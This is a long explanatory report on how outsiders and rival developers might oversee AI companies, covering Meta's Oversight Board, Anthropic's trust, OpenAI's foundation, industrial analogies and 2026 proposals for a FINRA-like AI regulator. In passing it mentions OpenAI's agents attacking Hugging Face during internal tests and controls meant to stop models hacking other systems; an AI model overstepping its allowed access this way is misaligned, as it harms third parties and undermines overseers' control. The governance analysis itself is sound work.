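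## Can an outside body bind a company that keeps control of its model?

Developers have little reason to grant users a veto, but three large technology companies have given outsiders some formal power over their decisions. Meta set up a board that can overrule its decisions on individual posts. Anthropic lets a trust elect most of its directors. OpenAI answers to a nonprofit foundation, on terms that two state attorneys general negotiated. All three companies still run their own systems, so the value of these arrangements depends on what happens when the outsiders and the company disagree.

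### What the owner keeps

Any decision about a proprietary model depends on its owner, which holds the weights and most of the evidence and can usually rewrite the terms of use.

Outsiders can have several kinds of power over such a company, and each leaves the owner some room:

| Power | What the outsiders can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rulings | Decide particular cases | Change the general rule for later cases |
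| Board seats | Vote on the company's decisions and, with a majority, replace the chief executive | Control most of what the directors hear |
| Veto | Stop a release or a change of rules | Act where the veto doesn't reach, such as internal use |
| Contract rights | Go to court or arbitration over a broken promise | Let the contract expire |
| Access to evidence | Inspect logs and tests, and question staff | Ignore the findings |

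The powers depend on one another. Directors won't dismiss a chief executive over a fault they never hear about, and an inspector who finds the fault achieves little if nobody has to act on it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg suggested a kind of "Supreme Court" for Facebook in 2018, when the company faced criticism over leaked personal data and violent posts. Facebook, now Meta, published the Oversight Board's charter in 2019, and the Board issued its first decisions in January 2021.

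A user who has exhausted Meta's appeals process can ask the Oversight Board to restore a post or take one down, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board picks a small number, judges them by Meta's published rules and international human rights law, and publishes its reasons. Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, which Meta must respond to publicly but doesn't have to adopt.

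In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his accounts.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, with $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back, but it remains the only contributor, according to Just Security, so it will decide whether the Board continues once the money runs out. Meta also chose many of the original members, but the Board, which has 21 members, now recruits new ones itself.

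Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record for advice a company is free to reject. But this figure counts a clearer sentence on a help page the same as a rewritten policy, and companies more readily accept recommendations that require little of them.

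In a 2022 review, David Wong and Luciano Floridi credited Meta's Oversight Board with making moderation more transparent and being willing to overrule Meta, but found that its jurisdiction was narrow, its impact limited, and its precedents under Meta's control. The Board has issued just over 200 decisions in five and a half years, about one every ten days, while Meta removes millions of posts a day. The Board's decisions therefore affect most users only if Meta applies their reasoning to similar posts.

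The Board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. The company also told the Board that cross-check, its separate review system for prominent accounts, affected only a small number of decisions. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from the company later showed that the system covered 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board then complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming, but it had not discovered the system's size itself.

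In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April its Oversight Board criticised the changes as hasty. The Board could still order Meta to take down a particular post but could not make the company restore the old rules.

### Judging a post and judging a model

Yoshino and Lemos advise AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons. They want these bodies to have irrevocable funding and members from around the world who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. Each body should have a duty to act, and the company should have to respond publicly to its advice as well as its rulings. The body's standards should be hard for the company to change when they become inconvenient, and could come from human rights law or from commitments such as the constitution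 Anthropic wrote for Claude. They think the constitution falls short for this purpose because it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

These features would make an oversight body more independent, but an AI model is harder to judge than a post. Everyone on a panel can look at the same post, and Meta can restore it if the panel asks. A model may answer the same question differently the next time, and most of its answers are private. By the time a panel finds that an answer was dangerous, the user has already read it.

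The remedy is also harder. An order to restore a post specifies exactly what Meta must do, but an order to stop giving a certain kind of answer requires new training, a new filter or a new system prompt, any of which may spoil other answers. The panel would also have to check whether the change worked. If a model gave a particular kind of bad advice in one conversation in a thousand and the developer said it had halved that rate, testers would need about 47,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the claim at the usual 5% significance level.

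The number of cases could also be a problem. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. If users appealed one answer in ten million, the panel would get 250 appeals a day, roughly as many as the Oversight Board has decided since it began.

This kind of panel works better for decisions the company itself makes, such as banning a user, retiring a version or changing what it tells people. Anthropic's hidden weakening of some Claude Fable 5 answers would have suited such a panel well. It was a single decision, the panel could have compared it with Anthropic's written commitments to honesty, and Anthropic could reverse it in days. But no user could have appealed, because affected users didn't know about it. A panel would have needed the power to open a case itself and to see changes before they took effect.

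### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, outsiders elect directors but do not judge cases. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The shares earn no money, and the trustees own no part of the company.

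The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the trustees believed that the company was about to release a dangerous model, they could not stop the release or dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, who could then outvote the other three to do either. The process suits a slow disagreement about the company's direction better than an urgent one about a release.

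The trust's control also depends on its board seats being filled. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. For several months, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but could not have outvoted management.

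The trust also had less influence over safety policy than its name suggests. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026, the company's policy required it only to consult the trust. The trust did not gain its fourth director until April. The trustees in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

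The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In August one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected his judgement. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason not to upset it, which is partly why Yoshino and Lemos prefer longer, protected terms.

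### Who can overrule the trust

For three years outsiders could not read the agreement governing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They knew from statements by Anthropic and its lawyers that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* collects these statements and quotes the lawyers, who called the provision "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. It also quotes the lawyers' account of who can enforce the agreement, which lists the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but not users.

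On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the papers for its share sale and attached the trust agreement, which Rijo (2026) lists in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. American securities law thus led to more disclosure than three years of outside pressure had.

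The filing also changed who has the final say. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares the company sells. That share controls the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Other employees get a separate class of shares that vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the lawyers' failsafe now protects the people who run the company more than it protects outside investors.

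There is a case for this, since the founders may care more about the company's mission than the investors who would otherwise control it, and outsiders with no money at stake can make bad decisions too. The founders' special share also disappears once most of them have left, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trust would then be strongest when its creators are no longer there to influence it. Until then, it can check the founders only if enough employees side with it.

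The trust has no public record of reasoned decisions like the Oversight Board's. It contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but the report is a company document.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business that the nonprofit controlled. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

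OpenAI's directors had full legal authority over the company, but they could not run it without its staff. The staff sided with the chief executive and could leave to work for Microsoft, so the directors' formal control counted for little.

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, objected, and OpenAI changed its plan. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Jennings agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out:

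- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and receives the same information as the company's directors.
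- Within a year, at least two foundation directors must have no seat on the company's board.

The conditions on OpenAI are stronger than anything in Anthropic's arrangement in that an official outside the company can act if the foundation fails in its duty. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, foundation directors must report to the attorneys general of Delaware and California twice a year, and senior company staff must report to them every quarter. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its rights over the company. Both officials reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

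The arrangement's weak point is that the foundation may not use its powers. The last commitment on the list was necessary because, when the deal closed, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards would have to overrule their own decisions. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

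The public can't easily find out either, because the committee's decisions are secret, as Just Security notes. The committee's remit includes development as well as release, so it covered the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee had asked for better safeguards beforehand.

The attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and they won the commitments when OpenAI needed their consent. They will have less influence now that the restructuring is complete, except through a lawsuit that they might lose.

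### When the owner sells what the guardians protect

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker, in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission (Fortune, 2026). The directors used their powers in 2021, when they supported the company's decision to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling in the territories. The independent directors sued and later settled.

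Legal scholars cited by Fortune describe a "Ben & Jerry's risk" that guardians may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. The Ben & Jerry's case can equally support giving guardians more power, because its guardians had a say over the brand while Unilever still owned the business and could sell part of it.

An AI developer could similarly license its weights to a company that no trust or foundation controls. According to loops, Anthropic's charter partly guards against this by requiring the company to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. This gives the trust time to act through the directors it elects, though that may not help if one of the trust's seats is empty.

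### Companies and critics at the same table

Many industries have tried a less demanding arrangement, in which companies and their critics sit on the same body, agree on standards and review whether members meet them. Companies join to improve their reputation and because the alternative may be a law. The nonprofit MSI Integrity spent ten years studying 40 of these bodies, known as multi-stakeholder initiatives, which set human rights standards in industries from mining to clothing.

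MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) concluded that multi-stakeholder bodies do not effectively hold companies to account, protect people from abuses or help victims get a remedy, though it found them useful for learning, discussion and building trust. After reaching this conclusion, the organisation changed its work and now promotes businesses in which workers and communities take part in governance.

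"Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast," a reply to the report in *Rethinking MSIs* from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, points to how the events of 2020 exposed the weakness of governments. This is a fair reply where the state is absent, since a weak standard may be better than none. But it doesn't answer the finding that people who rely on these bodies for protection often don't receive it.

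Two technology bodies fit this pattern. One is the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had handed over account information that helped China imprison the journalist Shi Tao, and the companies had faced hostile questions in Congress. Members promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments make demands. Independent assessors examine how each company does this, and a board that includes the companies' critics decides whether it is making a good-faith effort. In the 2018–19 round, all eleven companies passed.

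The companies may all have deserved to pass, but outsiders can hardly check because the assessors' full reports are confidential. Members sometimes couldn't see the evidence either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left in 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Secrecy orders had kept the companies from telling their partners what the government was demanding, so the foundation could no longer vouch for them.

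Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and civil society organisations hold seats on its board. It has published detailed guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models safely, which members can follow or ignore. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change the attitude of the member companies. Access Now was one of about a hundred partners, and its departure had little effect on those companies, which kept their models and customers.

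### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with international and Bangladeshi unions, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. The Accord brought companies and their critics together, as the bodies MSI Integrity studied did, but it was very different from them because it was a contract.

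It worked like this:

1. Brands paid for the scheme in proportion to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.
2. Independent engineers inspected every factory that supplied a member brand and published the results by name.
3. The factory had to repair the faults by a deadline, and its customers had to make sure that it could afford to.
4. If the owner refused, every member brand had to stop buying from that factory.
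5. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and have a court enforce the result.

The fifth step had real force. Gap refused to sign because it objected to the legal liability, which suggests it took the clause seriously. In 2016 the unions brought two arbitration cases against brands they said were failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

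By 2018 the Accord reported that some 1,600 factories, with about two million workers, had fixed about 85% of the faults found in its first inspections. These are the Accord's own figures, and the shock of Rana Plaza would probably have led to some repairs anyway. But outsiders can check named factories, published faults and dated repairs much more easily than a finding of good faith.

The Accord was less successful at keeping its role in Bangladesh. Factory owners and the government resented that foreign brands and unions held this power, and a court ordered the Accord to close its local office. After negotiations, a new council took over inspections in 2020, and the owners of the inspected factories held a third of its seats. Brands and unions still signed a new binding agreement in 2021.

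### Who could hurt an AI company by leaving?

The Accord was funded by many companies, so no single one could shut it down by withdrawing. Its inspectors could enter the factories. The brands' commitments were binding for a fixed term, and the unions could enforce them without the brands' permission. The Oversight Board has similar binding power over individual posts, and its funding is secure for a limited time, but its access to evidence depends on Meta's cooperation.

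The Accord's most important feature is that it did not need the factories' agreement. They complied because they would otherwise have lost orders from the brands that had signed it. An AI agreement on the same plan would not need the developers' consent. Hospitals, banks, governments and software companies that buy access to models could promise one another, and a group representing users and affected people, to buy only from developers that admit independent inspectors and act on what they find. Most of a developer's business customers are too small to influence it alone, but a few hundred large ones acting together would be hard to ignore.

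This would be harder than it was for clothing. A brand could choose among thousands of factories, but buyers who need the strongest models have only a handful of suppliers. If all those suppliers refused inspection, customers would have to either break their promise or move to weaker open-weight models. Competitors who jointly refuse to buy also need legal advice, since antitrust authorities may object. The Accord also followed a disaster after which newspapers around the world showed the brands' labels in the rubble.

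In 2023, OpenAI employees got their chief executive reinstated within days by threatening to leave. Employees could in principle use the same threat to demand an outside inspector. Anthropic's new employee shares weaken this threat a little. Rijo reports that anyone who leaves for a competitor loses the shares and the votes they carry on the few matters where employees have a say.

Lenders and suppliers already have enforceable penalties, agreed in advance, that safety bodies lack. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of cash for leased chips. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom can enforce that higher rate. A lender could write a similar clause that raises the rate after a missed safety inspection, without anyone having to dismiss a director or stop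 a release. But lenders want Anthropic to grow and repay them, so they are unlikely to ask for such a clause unless a law, an insurer or their own customers make them.

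## Can AI developers police one another?

An AI developer's rivals have a stronger motive to discipline it than its lenders do, and more expertise than its users. A company that tests a model for three months can lose customers to one that tests for three weeks, so it would like its competitor to face the same testing rule. Stockbrokers and nuclear power companies have set up oversight bodies for that reason, and in 2026 the largest AI developers proposed similar bodies for themselves.

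### Why rivals want common rules, and why they break them

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its competitors had made no such promise. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) treats this competitive pressure as the central problem of AI safety. A developer that releases a model later than its competitors may also lose the investors who would fund its next one. Thomas writes that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests.

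A common rule is easier to keep if each developer would gladly slow down as long as the others did, because they then need only proof that the others are slowing down. If each would rather race ahead while the others wait, they also need penalties. Their public statements don't show which is the case, since a company of either kind would call for everyone to slow down.

Developers also suffer for one another's mistakes. After the Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 in June, the White House pressed OpenAI to limit its next release too. A serious accident at one laboratory could lead to a harsh law for all of them, so even a purely selfish company has some reason to monitor the others.

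Agreements among rivals tend to come apart anyway. A company enjoys the goodwill that an industry code brings whether or not it does the costly work, and its competitors can't see its training runs or the models it uses internally. Suppose that skipping the agreed tests and releasing a month early earns a developer an extra $500 million, and that the others have a one in four chance of finding out. The penalty has to exceed

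$500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion

before cheating becomes a bad bet. If inspectors would catch it nine times in ten, about $556 million is enough.

Customers also worry when companies agree to delay their products, because it is hard to tell from outside whether the companies are protecting the public or their profits.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical makers responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes of practice covered subjects such as preventing pollution and transporting chemicals safely. Members reported on their own progress, no outsider checked the reports, and the association did not punish members that fell behind.

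Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the emissions that American factories must report to the federal government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of its size in the same line of business. The data covered about 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. Once the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a code without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

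Firms chose whether to belong, so members and non-members may have differed in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two papers from 2013. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% and cut accidents at their plants by more than two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while pollution harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary code will work best against failures that embarrass the developer and worst against harm to outsiders that nobody can trace back to it.

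### Nuclear power: hostages of one another

The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American company that ran a nuclear plant. Before the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

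INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. The team watches people work and then grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how they compare with their peers, and the industry's joint insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

INPO, a private body, spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had known about the problem for longer than the regulator, but its criticism led to change only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

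Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The regulator was tightening its own rules in the same years, so INPO doesn't account for the whole drop. Its inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

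Nuclear companies had little to lose by sharing safety lessons, because most sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers. AI developers do compete, and a rival's engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a lot of commercially valuable information. INPO also keeps each plant's grade secret, even from people who live beside the plant, which is a poor model for a service that wants the public's trust.

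### Web certificates: a gatekeeper with a switch

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document in which a company vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Dozens of companies can issue certificates for almost any site, so one careless issuer can endanger users everywhere. Issuers and browser makers write the rules together in an industry forum, but the browser makers enforce them by deciding which issuers their browsers accept.

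In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates, and created false certificates that somebody used to spy on Iranian users of Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

Symantec was a harder case, because it had issued close to a third of the web's valid certificates. In 2015 Google found that Symantec's staff had issued test certificates for Google's own sites without permission. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates publicly. In March 2017 Google's engineers said that Symantec had failed to check at least 30,000 certificates properly over several years, while Symantec put the number at 127. Google stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, to give websites time to switch. Symantec sold its certificate business before the process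 ended.

This is the strongest of the three examples because the penalty did not need the offender's consent and the evidence was public. Google's Chrome browser now requires every new certificate to appear in a public log, where outsiders can spot a false one. But Google was not a neutral judge, since it issues certificates itself.

Cloud companies or app stores could police AI developers by refusing to carry their products, much as browsers reject certificates from authorities they don't trust. But Google and Apple control the main app stores, and Google's assistant competes with the others there. A website's certificate is also much easier to check than a model, because it either matches the site's owner or it doesn't.

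### A forum and an accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The forum publishes guidance on testing and risk management, supports safety research, and since 2025 has given members an agreed way to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. By April 2026 every major American developer except xAI was a member. Thomas calls the forum an embryonic self-regulatory organisation (SRO), but notes that it has no legal authority, no compulsory membership and no government overseer. It can advise its members, much as the chemical association did.

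On 29 September 2026, after the disclosures about OpenAI's runaway agents, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-off pledge at the White House. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which calls for four layers of control at each company:

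1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

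The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and the text leaves room for a later law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Eastland 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the reports go to each company's own board and not to any public authority.

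The accord calls for each company to police itself, with very little policing between companies. It does not entitle Google to see OpenAI's audit, for example. Some of the steps were already in place, and OpenAI had a safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then too. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they have no right to see what the auditor finds.

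### The stockbrokers' model

Many of the 2026 proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms belong because they can't do business with the public otherwise, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can rewrite its rules. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a broker, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

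Thomas proposed an AI version in April, with compulsory membership under a new federal agency. Google adopted the structure in its June framework, calling its version a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and that testing could become a condition of selling in the United States once it had been shown to work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both praised the essay. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

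Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, according to the version of the story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. The reports didn't establish who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run.

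By September the companies were planning to go ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, with no government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would set benchmarks for the safety promises the three companies have already made, and they were still considering whether it should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes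 it as modelled on FINRA, but FINRA's power over its members comes from federal law and the SEC.

### How an AI version would work

The most detailed plan, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), was published on 30 July. It differs in several places from Thomas's April proposal, which suggests that the design is still unsettled.

Any American company that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. That threshold is about 200 times the computing that went into Covenant-72B, the large model trained over the internet, and only a handful of models on the market exceed it. The supervising agency would set the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves.

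Governors from outside the industry would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. In April Thomas wanted a seat for every member company, but by July he preferred elected industry seats, which make it harder for one company to push through rules that suit only itself. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

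New independent governors would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but with ten industry governors, this rule would let any five block a candidate they thought too critical, although those five would hold fewer than a quarter of the seats.

The Treasury plan would have the SEC as supervisor. The SEC knows SROs well but can't judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Thomas would build on the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which has more of that expertise but is hardly a stable foundation. Its director resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reported, and Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor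 would be open to political pressure.

Technical staff, helped by experts on loan from the companies, would draft the rules. The supervisor would have to approve each one, and could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the draft was inadequate. Thomas includes this power because an industry body might otherwise write one set of rules and stop. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. In April, Thomas suggested handling updates to AI tests the same way.

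Examiners would audit a developer's work from its choice of data through training to use, and models kept for internal use would also need to pass safety tests. Europe's AI Act may not reach that far. If a model scored above a set limit on a test of biological knowledge, for example, the developer would have to submit further results before releasing it. If it released the model without them, the body could fine it and suspend the model. Under the July plan, the SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, and leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the supervisor. This resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

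A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so the body would depend less on any one developer. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. A levy of half a per cent on OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would alone raise $250 million, enough for 200 such engineers and $50 million of other costs.

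| | White House accord | SAFA, as planned | Thomas's SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six companies, by choice | Three companies, by choice | Every developer above the threshold |
| Who checks | Each company's chosen auditor | Undecided | The body's own examiners |
| Penalties | None | None reported | Extra tests, fines, suspension |
| Government's part | The president signed it | None | Approves rules and hears appeals |
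| Position in early December 2026 | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | Needs an act of Congress |

Congress looks unlikely to pass that act soon. According to Duball, it was deadlocked on AI at the end of September and Trump opposed federal legislation. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust claims. Federal agencies would buy only from developers that follow the resulting standards.

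### Who would capture it?

FINRA's record is the usual evidence that an industry body goes easy on its members. Kahn quotes a former head of enforcement who said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that qualified.

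Thomas replies that companies capture ordinary agencies too, through lobbying that the public can't see. He adds that an AI body might have a dozen members, few enough for the government and the press to watch closely. He also expects rivals to want one another inspected, since some company will always gain when a rule is enforced against the others.

This last argument holds for rules that burden some members more than others, but it fails when a practice benefits all of them. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' association, FINRA's predecessor, did not stop it. Two finance professors exposed the pattern in 1994. AI developers would similarly share an interest in a vague definition of an incident, or in keeping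 test results secret.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that graded their securities. They propose using only non-industry money to define "safe" and letting the companies fund shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations, and the companies would commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would limit the companies' influence more than rules about board seats do. But the obvious source of non-industry money is Congress, whose unreliable funding is one reason people want an industry levy.

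### Newcomers, foreign firms and open models

Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that ruin small ones. Thomas doubts that this matters at the frontier, where training a model already costs far more than complying with the rules. That is fair for a start-up with billions to spend, but smaller laboratories already had grounds for complaint in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government met the big developers that month about a framework it would not publish.

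The July plan would ban American cloud hosts and other businesses from offering a foreign company's closed model unless the body had certified it. Foreign developers would get no vote, partly because their staff could not obtain security clearances. Open-weight models would have to be listed on a register of tested models, and anyone deploying one would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards. Individuals could still download unregistered models, which Thomas accepts because businesses account for most of the use. Kahn raises the case of a government that builds a dangerous model for its own army and does not want to sell it in the United States, which no American sales rule would cover.

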